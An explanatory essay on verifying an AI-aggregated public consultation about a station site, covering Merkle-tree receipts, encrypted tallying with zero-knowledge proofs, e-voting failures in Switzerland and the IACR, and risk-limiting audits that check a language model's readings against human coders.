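3. It repeats this, getting 2,500, then 1,250 and so on, until a single hash remains, the root. Where a level has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unpaired.
4. It prints the root in the newspaper.

With four records, the bottom hashes would be h₁ to h₄, the next level a = H(h₁, h₂) and b = H(h₃, h₄), and the root H(a, b). The author of record 3 needs just two hashes from the council, h₄ and a. She computes h₃ from her own comment, combines it with h₄ to get b, combines a with b to get the root, and compares it with the root in the newspaper. If anyone has changed a word of her comment, the two roots won't match.

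Each level adds one hash to this inclusion proof. For 10,000 records the tree needs 14 levels, because 2^13 is 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 448 bytes. A million records would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The council could cheat with such a tree in two ways. First, it could give the park's supporters one root and the auditor another, so that residents find their records in a list that nobody counts. Printing the root in a newspaper prevents this. Second, if 200 people send the same text from a campaign leaflet, the council could store the text once and give all 200 the same number. Each would find the record and take it for her own. Benaloh and colleagues describe the same trick with pseudonyms, where a dishonest authority gives one pseudonym to two people who are likely to vote alike. The trick fails if each resident's own phone chooses the random string,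 because then no two records are the same.

### How many people have to check

Suppose 10,600 people commented, with 4,600 for housing, 4,600 for the park and 1,400 for the market. The council deletes 600 park comments and reports that housing leads by 600. If each resident independently has a 0.5% chance of checking that their comment was recorded, the chance that at least one of the 600 people whose comments were deleted will notice is 1 − 0.995^600, or about 95%.

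On average, about 53 of the 10,600 residents would check, and three of them would find their comments missing. That 6% suggests, very roughly, that 600 comments are missing in total. Altering comments is harder to detect than deleting them, because it takes fewer alterations to have the same effect. Rewriting 300 park comments is enough to turn a tie into the reported lead, and the chance that someone notices falls to 78%.

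These figures also hold only if the council can't tell who is likely to check. If it can, it might delete only the comments of people who wrote by post or left no email address.

Experiments with voting machines suggest that people seldom check their printed ballots but usually notice changes when they do. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, held a mock election with 108 people in the Houston area. The screen showed each person's true choices, but the experimenters secretly altered some of them on the printed ballot. Only 25 people (23%) looked at the printout, and 19 of them noticed a change. Reminders made the largest difference, as 44% of the people who got them looked, compared with 2% of the others. People also looked more often at shorter ballots (33% with five contests, 14% with forty).

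In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) told 64 people to search for differences. They made four mistakes in 1,440 contests, which the study reports as 99.8% accuracy. That figure slightly overstates how well they detected changes, because most of the contests were unaltered. If the experimental groups were equal in size, participants missed three of 224 altered contests. Checking a ballot of five contests took them about a minute.

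Participants in both experiments had a list of the candidates they were supposed to choose, so they could compare line by line. A resident has only her memory, although she would surely notice if her comment now argued for the wrong option. According to the 2020 study, real voters would probably look more often than paid volunteers because they care about the outcome. Residents in a consultation may check less often, because returning to a website two weeks later takes more effort than glancing at a sheet of paper. The 0.5% is therefore a guess. If residents checked at the same 2% rate as the people who got no reminders, somebody would almost certainly notice the 600 deletions.

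The council can cheaply improve the odds of detecting a problem by sending everyone a reminder with a link to an independent checking page, which can also count its visitors. Bernhard and colleagues distinguish a *verifiable* election, which people can check, from a *verified* one, which people have checked. Without a visitor count, nobody knows whether the town's election was verified or only verifiable.

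The 2020 study recommends sending teams of testers to vote on the machines from a script during polling hours, so that any wrong printout must be the machine's fault. The testers have to imitate ordinary voters, because malicious software might recognise them if they work unusually fast. The station auditor could likewise send test comments from ordinary phones and look for them in the public record, as long as the council removes them before the count.

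### Invented participants

Now suppose that only 9,400 people commented, with 4,000 for housing, 4,000 for the park and 1,400 for the market. The council then adds 600 invented comments for housing. Every resident who commented finds their record, so nobody complains. The invented comments needn't look suspicious, because a language model can write 600 different, plausible ones in minutes.

Bernhard and colleagues therefore want people to be able to check the list of those who voted, a property they call *eligibility verifiability*. The council would publish the names of the participants separately from the comments, and the auditor could then do three things:

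- She counts the names. If there are 10,000 records but only 9,400 names, 600 records have no author.
- She compares the names with the electoral register, looking for duplicates, outsiders and people who have died.
- She writes to a random sample of the people on the list and asks whether they took part. She uses the addresses in the register, since the council could have put false ones in its own file.

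The last step matters most, because a dishonest council would use the names of real residents who stayed at home. If 600 of the 10,000 names belong to people who never commented, an auditor who gets 50 answers has about a 95% chance of hearing from at least one of them. But those people may be the least likely to answer.

The register also leaves out some people who are allowed to take part, such as foreign residents who have no vote. An eligibility list can show that there are no more records than eligible people, and a survey can show that those people really took part, but neither shows who wrote which comment. Publishing names would also reveal who took part, which some residents may not want their neighbours to know.

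### Adding up open records

If the comments are public, the third check is simple. The council publishes every record with its reading. Anyone can download the file, rebuild the tree, compare its root with the one printed in the newspaper, check that each record has exactly one reading, and count the readings with a spreadsheet. Two people who follow the published rule must get the same totals.

A single objector can therefore be right even when everyone else accepts the result. Benaloh and colleagues would ignore a checking program that merely reports an error, but would let a program overturn a result if it gives specific evidence that others can confirm. They wouldn't dismiss a small discrepancy in the addition, because software that adds wrongly can be off by a million as easily as by one.

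### Adding up votes that nobody may read

If the residents' choices are secret, the council can add them up while they are still encrypted. Exponential ElGamal encryption makes this possible, and small numbers are enough to show how. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23, so 8 × 8 = 64 becomes 18. The base is 2, the secret key is 3 and the public key is 2³ = 8. To encrypt a vote *v*, which is 1 for the park and 0 otherwise, a phone picks a random number *r* and computes the pair

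(2^*r*, 2^*v* × 8^*r*).

| Vote *v* | Random number *r* | 2^*r* | 2^*v* × 8^*r* | Encrypted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 × 18 = 36, remainder 13 | (4, 13) |
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 1 × 2 = 2 | (16, 2) |
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 2 × 13 = 26, remainder 3 | (18, 3) |

The two park votes look different because their random numbers differ. Anyone can now multiply the pairs. The first parts give 4 × 16 × 18 = 1,152, which leaves a remainder of 2, and the second parts give 13 × 2 × 3 = 78, which leaves a remainder of 9. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product (2, 9) is an encryption of 1 + 0 + 1.

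To open the combined vote, the key-holder raises its first part to the power of the secret key, 2³ = 8, and divides its second part, 9, by the result. Dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3 here, because 8 × 3 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. Multiplying gives 9 × 3 = 27, which leaves 4, or 2². The exponent is the number of votes for the park, so the key-holder learns that two people voted for it without opening any individual vote.

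Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long because a secret key as small as 3 is easy to guess. The powers of 2 in this example also repeat after eleven steps, so eleven votes would give the same result as none. For the station site, each phone would send three pairs, one for each option. A ranking works in a similar way if the phone breaks it into comparisons: housing above park, housing above market, park above market. The sums then show how many people prefer each option to each of the others.

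The multiplication alone leaves two ways to cheat. A phone could encrypt 100 instead of 1, and the key-holder could announce a false total. A *zero-knowledge proof* closes both gaps, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the hidden data. The key-holder can prove that she knows the secret key behind the public key 8 like this:

1. She picks a random number, say 4, and publishes 2⁴ = 16.
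2. A checker challenges her with a number, say 2.
3. She answers with 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, in which the random 4 hides her key.
4. The checker computes 2^10, which leaves 12, and 16 × 8², which also leaves 12. The two agree, so he accepts.

Someone without the key could answer only a challenge guessed beforehand. To prove that the total is right, the key-holder follows the same steps with both the base and the first part of the encrypted total, which shows that the same key applies to both. (In the example both numbers happen to be 2.) A related proof lets each phone show that its vote is 0 or 1 without revealing which. In practice the challenge is a hash of the published values, so no checker has to be present and anyone can verify the proof later.

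The other common method is *verifiable mixing*. Several servers take turns shuffling the encrypted votes and re-encrypting them, and each proves that it has altered none of them. The officials decrypt the votes one by one only after every server has done this. Mixing also works for written comments, because it returns each text without its sender's name.

### Audit-or-Cast

ElGamal encryption lets a voter prove how she voted, which is a weakness when people might sell their votes or vote under pressure. The mother's phone has the random number it used, which is 2. With that number she can show her landlord that (4, 13) contains a vote for the park, so he can pay her for it or punish her.

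*Audit-or-Cast* (Rojjha, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol meant to prevent this. It relies on several talliers, organisations that count together but don't trust one another.

1. The phone splits the vote into random shares, one for each tallier. With remainders after division by 23, a vote of 1 could become 5, 9 and 10, which add up to 24.
2. It sends each tallier a commitment to that tallier's share. This commitment hides the share but fixes it, as a hash with a random string would.
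3. Each tallier multiplies the commitment by a random factor of its own and publishes the result. The voter doesn't know the factor, so she can't prove to her landlord what the published number contains.
4. The voter chooses at random between *audit* and *cast*. If she audits, the talliers send her their factors, and her phone removes these and checks that its own commitments remain. The ballot is then void and she starts again. If she casts, the ballot is final and the phone sends the talliers their shares.
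5. Each tallier adds up its shares. One of them combines the sums and publishes the winner with a zero-knowledge proof, but without the totals.

If a tallier has altered a commitment, the messages it signed are proof. Rojjha and colleagues calculate that each audit exposes a cheating tallier with probability 1/2, so the chance of escaping detection after *k* audits is 1/2^*k*. This assumes the tallier cheats every time. A tallier that alters a single ballot has a 1/2 chance of escaping detection, because the voter may cast that ballot instead of auditing it. Altering many ballots is much riskier. Even if voters audited only 2% of ballots, a tallier that altered 300 of them would have about a 0.2% chance of escaping detection.

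The claim that the protocol also works when the voter's own device is untrustworthy is harder to accept. As described, the audit compares the published number with her phone's commitment. A phone that committed to "housing" from the start would pass, unless she opened the commitment on a second device. The proof of correctness also assumes that the public list is honest. Rojjha and colleagues leave trials with large numbers of voters to future work.

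The protocol is designed to hide the totals, partly because a narrow win weakens the winner's mandate. Hiding them would be a drawback for the station site, because the auditor's pass mark depends on how the errors compare with the lead.

### Secrecy against openness

A published list can identify people even if it has no names on it. In Georgia, scanners shuffle the electronic ballot records before publication, but researchers found in 2022 that a software flaw lets people restore the original order. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in U.S. elections*, Max Springer of Princeton University gave the researchers' report to a publicly available AI assistant, which undid the shuffling for the state's May 2026 primary. He could then match most ballots to specific voters using early-voting lists, scanner logs and check-in records from the counties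 he examined.

The flaw doesn't let anyone change a vote. Many other places have installed the manufacturer's fix, but Georgia has not done so in time for the November midterms. An agency lawyer argued that the state hadn't certified the update and that installing it would take months. Instead, officials are withholding some records and having a vendor scramble the order again before releasing the rest. This protects voters but gives the public less to check. Marilyn Marks of the Coalition for Good Governance wants the machines to stop recording the identifying details.

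The council can follow her advice by deleting arrival times and sorting the records by hash. But shuffling or mixing the records doesn't help when the text of a comment identifies its author. The whole street would know who wrote "From my kitchen at number 4 I look straight onto the platform", and a friend may recognize the mother even from her single sentence.

How much it matters depends on what the council has promised. The council can make all comments public if the form warns people before they write, although some will then write less frankly or stay away. If it promises secrecy, it can publish only the tree of hashes and show the full texts to the auditor and the two readers the campaigns nominated. Residents can still find their own records, but they can no longer recount everyone's and have to trust those three people. The council could compromise by publishing the texts with personal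 details blacked out, but the auditor would then have to check that nobody also blacked out words that affect the count, such as "park".

### Two failures

In 2019 Switzerland tested a new internet voting system from Swiss Post, the national postal company, and published its source code. The system's servers mixed the encrypted votes, and each server had to prove that it had altered none of them. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, showed that a server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification.

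The fault lay in the commitments inside the proof. To commit to a value *a*, the server picks a random number *r* and computes H^*r* × G^*a*. The commitment fixes *a* only if nobody knows which power of H gives G. The program produced its numbers by raising a base to a random power, so whoever ran it could keep the power. For example, let H = 2 and G = 2³ = 8, again taking remainders after division by 23. A commitment to 1 with the random number 2 is 2² × 8 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9. Somebody who knows the power 3 can later claim that it was a commitment to 0 with the random number 5, because 2⁵ × 8⁰ is also 32, and no check of the finished proof can reveal the switch.

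Lewis and colleagues produced a false proof that passed verification, and two other researchers independently found the same fault. The fix is to derive the numbers used in the commitments from a public calculation that rules out a hidden exponent, and to have every checker repeat that calculation. Audit-or-Cast uses the same kind of commitments, so its operators would have to do the same.

The system already had a mathematical proof of security, but the proof assumed that the mixing was sound. Lewis and colleagues saw no evidence that the fault was deliberate or that it was accidental. It looked like an honest mistake, but they point out that a saboteur would want a deliberate fault to look accidental.

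The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) acknowledged that nobody could have detected tampering, but said that the system then in use was unaffected. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, showed that the new system also derived the challenges for its zero-knowledge proofs badly, so a cheating server could have "proved" that valid votes were nonsense. Another fault, in the voters' own checks, affected the existing system too, and Swiss Post withdrew it from the vote of 19 May. The Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019) reports no sign that anyone had manipulated earlier votes.

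The open test worked, because outsiders found the faults before the new system counted a binding vote. Baloglu, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) rank the current Swiss Post system among the most advanced in political use, but they argue that it still needs computer-checked proofs and better protection against a corrupt setup.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to annul its 2025 election because it could not decrypt the result, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Members had voted for their officers with Helios, an internet voting system that adds up encrypted votes. Three trustees each held part of the secret key, and decryption required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. The association scheduled a new election from 21 November to 20 December in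 which any two parts would be enough, NDTV reported, and Yung resigned as trustee.

The new rule is more reliable but protects secrecy less. If each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing their part of the key, a rule that requires all three parts will fail about 3% of the time, and a rule that requires any two will fail about 0.03% of the time. But the two-part rule lets two dishonest trustees read individual votes.

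In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had similar trouble in a real public vote. SRF's *E-Voting-Panne* describes how the canton couldn't open 2,048 electronic votes because the USB sticks with the code failed. The canton suspended internet voting until the end of the year. It told Swissinfo that the voting system itself was not to blame, while public prosecutors opened an investigation into possible electoral fraud. In the station case, 2,048 unreadable votes would be more than three times the lead, so the trustees should rehearse the decryption with test votes and the actual keys before the form opens.

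### Text still needs a reader

Encrypted addition needs each input as a 0 or a 1. A tick is already in that form, and a phone can convert a ranking by splitting it into comparisons. The mother's sentence about homes and children has to be classified as "park" by a model first, normally on the council's server and from unencrypted text. If the model files 300 park comments under housing, these checks won't detect it, because every resident will still find her record, every proof will hold, and the encrypted sum will come to exactly 4,600 for housing.

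If the form asks the mother to confirm the model's reading of her comment, her phone can encrypt a mark that she has approved herself, and the three checks cover it like any other vote. This doesn't work for letters, or for comments that the model reads only after the form has closed. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a particular model produced a particular reading, but not that the reading is right, so somebody has to reread these letters and comments and compare them with the model's readings.

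## Checking by sample how the AI read the inputs

Rereading all 10,000 comments would show how well the model read them, but it would take one person about 167 hours. Election officials have the same problem with paper ballots. In 2008 the statistician Philip Stark published the first method for a *risk-limiting audit*, a recount that may stop early. People reread randomly drawn ballots until the sample strongly supports the announced winner. If it never does, they count every ballot, and their count replaces the machine's.

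The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count when the announced winner is wrong. With a limit of 5%, if housing were wrongly announced as the winner, the audit would have at least a 95% chance of going to a full count. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in an introduction to the method, warn that people sometimes mistake the limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. If housing did win, the audit takes time but can't change the result, as long as the people who do the full count read accurately.

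The method also needs records that nobody has tampered with. Lindeman and Stark write that the audit "might be mere theater" without good evidence that no ballots were altered, added or lost. The auditor of the station count therefore has to finish the checks on receipts, names and totals before rereading anything.

### Reading without the AI's answer

One form of the audit ignores the individual machine readings and simply polls the ballots. Its best-known version is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*, introduced for elections. For the station site it works like this:

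1. The auditor starts with a score T of 1.
2. She draws a comment at random and reads it without seeing the AI's reading.
3. If the comment is for housing, she multiplies T by 1.070. If it is for the park, she multiplies T by 0.930. For the market or an unclear comment, she leaves T alone.
4. When T reaches 20, she confirms that housing beat the park. Until then she keeps drawing, or gives up and has people read everything.

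The multipliers come from the published totals. Of the 8,600 comments for housing or the park, 53.5% were for housing. In a tie it would have been 50%, and 53.5 divided by 50 is 1.070. T therefore measures how much more probable the sample is if the published shares are right than if the two options tied. After *n* comments for housing or the park, of which *k* were for housing,

T = (0.535^*k* × 0.465^(*n*−*k*)) / 0.5^*n*.

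*PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022) gives the same ratio, and its rule is to stop when the ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the risk limit. With α = 0.05, that is 20. The rule is safe because in a true tie T is as likely to grow by 7% as to shrink by 7%, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts such a game with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. A tie is the wrong outcome that is hardest to detect, so the risk is lower if the park actually won. The auditor keeps a similar score for housing against the market, and it reaches 20 much sooner.

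The average length of the audit follows from the logarithm of T. If the totals are right, each draw adds an average of

0.46 × ln 1.0698 + 0.40 × ln 0.9302 = 0.0021.

ln T must reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 1,430 draws. T usually overshoots 20 a little, so the average is about 1,450 draws. The same calculation with Lindeman and Stark's settings for a winner with 55% of the vote gives about 480 ballots, which matches their published figure.

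At a minute per comment, checking the average sample of 1,450 comments takes about 24 hours, but the council should allow more time. According to *rlacalc*, an online calculator for these audits, about a quarter of audits need only 41% of the average sample, which is roughly 600 comments for the station site. One in ten needs more than twice the average (roughly 2,900 comments), and one in a hundred needs more than four times the average (roughly 5,800).

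The auditor may look at T after every draw without raising the risk, so BRAVO avoids the problem of repeated samples eventually passing by luck. Officials usually prefer to draw ballots in large rounds. Broadrick and colleagues prove that their method, which the Rhode Island Board of Elections tried in 2021, keeps the risk limit even if someone chooses the size of the next round after seeing the last one. Stark (2022) notes in *ALPHA* that another weakness of BRAVO is that it can't take advantage of sampling in which no ballot comes up twice.

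### Comparing each reading with the AI's

The auditor can finish much sooner if she compares her reading of each sampled comment with the AI's. Every match is then evidence for the result, whereas in the poll a park comment is only weak evidence, because she expects many of them whichever option won. If housing's lead of 600 were false, at least 300 of the AI's readings (3%) would have to be wrong, and a sample of about a hundred would probably include one of them.

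The number of draws she needs if she finds no errors is

*n* = (2γ / *m*) × ln(1/α).

Here *m* is the lead as a share of all records, or 0.06. The constant γ (gamma), which must exceed 1, determines how heavily an error counts. Lindeman and Stark use 1.03905, which gives (2.078 / 0.06) × 3.0, or about 104 draws, which take less than two hours to read.

*SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) gives a more general formula for the initial sample size, which reduces to the one above if the plan allows for no errors. With the paper's suggested settings, which allow for a few small errors, the sample is 140. Lindeman and Stark give the sample size for a 10% risk limit as 4.8 divided by *m*. The simpler formula above gives 4.79 divided by *m*, which rounds to the same figure.

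Election offices often can't run such a comparison because their scanners don't report how they interpreted each ballot. An AI aggregation system has to produce a reading for every record before it can add them up, so the council only has to save the list of readings and publish its hash before drawing the sample. The council can also sample individual comments, whereas counties often store ballots in boxes and count whole batches. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 random ballots can reveal almost as much as 100 random precincts.

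If the auditor draws a record that the council can't produce, they should assume the worst case and count it as a park comment that the AI read as housing. Otherwise the council could hide an embarrassing record by losing it. Benaloh and colleagues make the same worst-case assumption about missing ballots in SOBA.

### Where the comparison stalls

Each error that favoured housing lengthens the audit. Let *o* be the number of sampled park comments that the AI read as housing, and *u* the number of housing comments that it read as park. The auditor can stop after

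*n* = (2γ / *m*) × [ln(1/α) + *o* × ln(γ/(γ − 1)) − *u* × ln((γ + 1)/γ)]

draws, which for the station site comes to about 104 + 114*o* − 23*u*. An unclear comment that the AI read as housing adds about 23.

An error in the park's favour offsets only about a fifth of an error in housing's favour. Lindeman and Stark's printed rule puts the offset at 88%, but that figure doesn't follow from the formula behind it and is probably a mistake. An auditor who used it could confirm wrong results more often than the risk limit allows.

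Suppose that 1% of all comments are park comments that the AI read as housing. On average, the auditor finds one such error in every hundred draws, and each error adds 114 draws. She therefore falls further behind as she works, and the audit ends in a full count, which protects against a wrong result but saves no work. Housing would still have won, because the 100 misread comments reduce its lead only from 600 to 400.

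This tuning suits ballot scanners. Lindeman and Stark write that a scanner should very rarely give one candidate's vote to another, so they chose a γ that makes an error-free audit short and such an error expensive. A larger γ makes the audit more tolerant:

| γ | Draws if there are no errors | Draws added per park comment read as housing | Share of such errors at which the audit stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
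| 1.03905 | 104 | 114 | 0.9% |
| 1.2 | 120 | 72 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 200 | 46 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 999 | 35 | 2.8% |

No setting of γ works at a 3% error rate, because errors at that rate eliminate housing's lead. If the errors run in both directions, a large γ helps considerably. With 2% of comments moved each way, the audit would stall at the usual γ but finish after about 1,070 draws at γ = 10. Even then, the comparison takes only about a quarter less work than polling the comments. The auditor has to fix γ in the committed folder before she sees any errors.

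### Scanners and language models

The method normally has few errors to deal with, as Georgia's 2026 audits show. *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026) describes twenty people rolling a ten-sided die in public to select ballots for the state's risk-limiting audit in May. County workers then counted those ballots by hand from the printed words. *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (The Citizen, 2026) reports that workers counted 401 batches after the June runoff, and their totals agreed with the machines' by more than 99.99%. An official had posted the hash of the machine totals before the count was complete, so anyone could check that the state hadn't adjusted them.

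Georgia also runs a separate audit in which software checks the images of all ballots. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reports that the November 2026 audit found 204 discrepancies in 4.2 million ballots, or about one in 20,000. Only 14 were on machine-printed ballots cast in person. Hand-marked ballots are a fairer comparison with free text, because pen marks need interpreting. In the June runoff, all 23 discrepancies were on hand-marked ballots, an accuracy of 99.93% according to CBS News' *Georgia ballot audit finds 23 discrepancies*. Even at that higher error rate, a sample of 104 would have only about a 7% chance of including an error.

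Language models that sort free text make far more errors, although the published scores don't directly measure how many votes would be wrong. The British government's evaluations of Consult mostly report an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of *recall* and *precision*. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's themes that the reviewer accepted. F1 falls sharply if either is low. If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and the model assigns only A, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

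*Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.76 on the Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. A government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, gives 0.79 and 0.82 for a call for evidence by the Independent Water Commission, where human reviewers scored 0.74 when compared with each other.

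*Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability and health benefits. Individual reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers, and the F1 score between its themes and theirs was 0.816. When two people reviewed the same answers, they chose identical themes 65% of the time, and the F1 score between them was 0.710. The Incubator concludes that reviewers agree with Consult more than with one another.

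That conclusion deserves some caution, because the reviewers started from Consult's themes and changed what they disliked. If two people each leave 73% of answers unchanged, and choose independently which ones to change, only 53% of answers will be left unchanged by both. The two people will therefore differ from each other more often than either differs from Consult, even if Consult reads no better than they do. The comparison can't establish how often Consult would match someone who hadn't seen its answer.

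Assigning several themes from a long list is also harder than choosing between housing, a park and a market. The station count is closer to the earlier test of whether responses were for or against a proposal, in which Consult matched a senior adviser about 85% of the time. A newer model might do much better, but even a 2% error rate would be about 400 times the discrepancy rate in Georgia's November audit, and could easily stall the usual comparison audit.

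The Incubator puts more weight on the ranking of themes than on exact counts. On average, its reviewers' corrections moved a theme half a place in the ranking, and only 4 of 140 common themes moved more than two places. This is good enough for an official who wants to know people's main concerns, but in the station count a move of one place changes the winner from housing to the park.

### Why the direction of errors matters more than accuracy

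Since a model will make errors, the auditor can estimate how far they distort the lead instead of requiring that there be almost none. She draws a fixed sample and counts the errors in each direction. An error between housing and the park counts double, as in the council's decision rule, so the overstatement as a share of all comments is

*d* = 2(*o* − *u*) / *n*.

Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty from drawing a sample, is about

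√[(4(*o* + *u*)/*n* − *d*²) / *n*].

Suppose she rereads 1,500 comments and finds 57 errors, all between housing and the park. The model's accuracy is 96.2%, but that doesn't tell her who won:

| | Errors in both directions | All errors favour housing |
|---|---|---|
| Park comments read as housing | 30 | 57 |
| Housing comments read as park | 27 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Overstatement of housing's lead | 0.4 points | 7.6 points |
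| 95% margin of error | ±2.0 points | ±1.9 points |
| Estimated true lead of housing | 5.6 points | −1.6 points |

With errors in both directions, the council's 6-point lead is safe. If all the errors favour housing, the best estimate puts the park ahead by 1.6 points, or 160 comments. The margin of error still allows a tiny lead for housing, so the auditor can neither confirm the council's result nor conclude that the park won. The council's rule then calls for a larger sample or a full count.

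This estimate relies on a normal approximation, which is reasonable with dozens of errors but poor with very few. A sample of 100 without any errors would give an overstatement of zero and a margin of error of zero, which plainly understates the uncertainty. The risk-limiting formula works in both situations if the auditor has chosen γ sensibly. With γ = 10, a sample whose errors split 30 to 27 between the two directions requires about 1,200 draws, so 1,500 are enough to confirm the result. With the usual γ, the same errors would require about 2,900. If all 57 errors favour housing, 1,500 draws aren't enough with either γ.

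The government's tests also contain signs that a tool's errors can lean towards missing themes or towards adding wrong ones. In the benefits consultation, reviewers added 19,047 themes that Consult had missed and removed only 6,498. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for a similar tool. Compared with independent human coding, the tool found 90% of the themes that people had assigned, but on average only 71% of the themes it assigned were correct. Assigning too few themes doesn't necessarily favour one side, but a model that does so will undercount support for the park if people tend to express that support in passing.

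An AI can also make more errors on some people's responses than on others'. The Department for Transport cites Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), who found that models' mistakes in coding interviews were related to characteristics of the people interviewed, though in no consistent pattern. In its own test on three questions, the department found no systematic difference in accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language. The Incubator likewise found almost the same F1 for people with a disability (0.819) and without one (0.815).

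These tests are useful, but a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unequally in a vote. It might read 96% of both tenants' and homeowners' comments correctly, but misread some tenants' comments about parks as being about housing and mark some homeowners' comments about housing as "unclear". To detect that, the auditor would have to count each kind of misreading separately for each group, and small groups would need larger samples.

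### Human coders

All these calculations compare the AI's reading with a true reading, which somebody has to supply. Lindeman and Stark assume that every ballot has one correct interpretation and want officials to settle the rules for finding it before the audit. The council's published definition of "for the park" provides such a rule for the station site, but people can still disagree about whether a particular sentence fits it.

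The coders should work blind, without seeing the AI's reading. The Department for Transport measured an F1 of 0.75 when people coded the responses independently, and 0.93 when they corrected the tool's answers. The two tests used different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of seeing the tool's answers. Still, the department recognises the risk of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. In the Incubator's trial the median review took 19 seconds, which leaves little time to form an independent view of a difficult response.

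Blind coders make mistakes too. In 2026 Wyoming required its counties to hand count 5% of the ballots in certain races and compare the results with the machines' counts. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that Campbell County's auditors found ten discrepancies and attributed all of them to mistakes by the people counting. Wyoming's counters typically erred by misidentifying ballots with too many marks or none. Coders in the station count will probably make similar mistakes with comments on the borderline between clear and "unclear".

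A few such mistakes can stall a strict audit. Suppose the AI reads every comment correctly, but the human coder misreads 3% of the housing comments as park comments and 3% of the park comments as housing comments. About 1.4% of her sample will then look like park comments that the AI counted as housing, which is enough to stall the usual comparison audit. A full count with the same rate of random mistakes would still put housing ahead, by about 564 comments instead of 600. Mistakes that mostly favour one option would be more dangerous because they could overturn a correct result.

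It is tempting to recheck only the comments on which the coder and the AI disagree. This catches the coder's slips, as recounts did in some Wyoming counties, but leaves every comment on which the coder and the AI made the same mistake. A better procedure would be:

1. The readers nominated by the housing and park campaigns both read every sampled comment, without seeing the AI's answer or each other's.
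2. Where they differ, a neutral third person reads the comment without knowing who chose what.
3. The auditor publishes the overstatement three times, using the housing reader's answers, the park reader's answers and the settled ones.

If the overstatement is 0.2 points based on the housing reader's answers and 2.5 points based on the park reader's, the 6-point lead may hold either way, in which case nobody has to decide whose reading is better. If one reader's answers support the result and the other's don't, the readers disagree about what residents meant, and a larger sample will measure that disagreement more precisely but won't resolve it. If two people each read all 1,500 comments at one minute per comment, they would need about 50 hours in total.

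Observers should also be able to check the coders. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) requires officials to publish the random seed and the algorithms, and to let observers see every audited ballot. If the council has promised to keep comments secret, it can still let the campaigns' observers read the 1,500 sampled ones under a duty of confidentiality, without publishing all 10,000.

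### Asking the authors

Human coders can establish how a careful stranger understands a comment, but the writer may have meant something else. Elections have a related problem with machines that print the voter's ballot. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* points out that an audit of these printouts can't limit the risk of a wrong outcome unless the "correct" outcome is defined as the one the printouts show. Similarly, an audit by human coders checks the AI's reading against the text of a comment, and only the writer can say whether that text expressed her wish.

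The auditor could write to the people who wrote the sampled comments and ask, "If the town could build only one of these, which would you choose?" She shouldn't mention the AI's reading, and she should ask before the council announces the totals. Otherwise, someone who wanted the market and learned that it came last might answer "park" to stop housing. That answer would be sincere as a new vote, but it wouldn't show that the AI had misread the original comment.

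Many authors won't answer. If 600 of the 1,500 don't reply, the auditor can't count each missing reply as an error in housing's favour, as she would a missing record, because no result could then pass the audit. Leaving out the comments without replies is risky too, since the park's supporters may be more likely to reply than housing's. The answers are therefore more useful as a test of the coders. If authors and coders agree on nearly all the comments whose authors reply, and their disagreements don't favour one option, the auditor has a better reason to trust the coders on the rest.

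Asking people to confirm the model's reading when they submit their comments avoids most of these problems, because the council has their answers before anyone knows the totals. To find out how many people accept a wrong suggested reading out of haste, the auditor should show a random few hundred residents a blank choice instead and compare their answers with the model's readings.

### A second AI as a check

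A second model could reread all 10,000 comments in minutes, which makes it an attractive substitute for human coders, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first model. Suppose each model misreads 4% of the comments. Both will misread about 16 of the same comments if their errors are independent, but 400 if they share all their errors, and they will agree on all 400.

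Models are likely to make the same errors if they learned from similar texts or received the same instruction. Two models might both count the mother's comment as support for housing because it mentions homes first, and misread 299 other park comments for the same reason. They would then agree that housing leads by 600 when the two options had tied.

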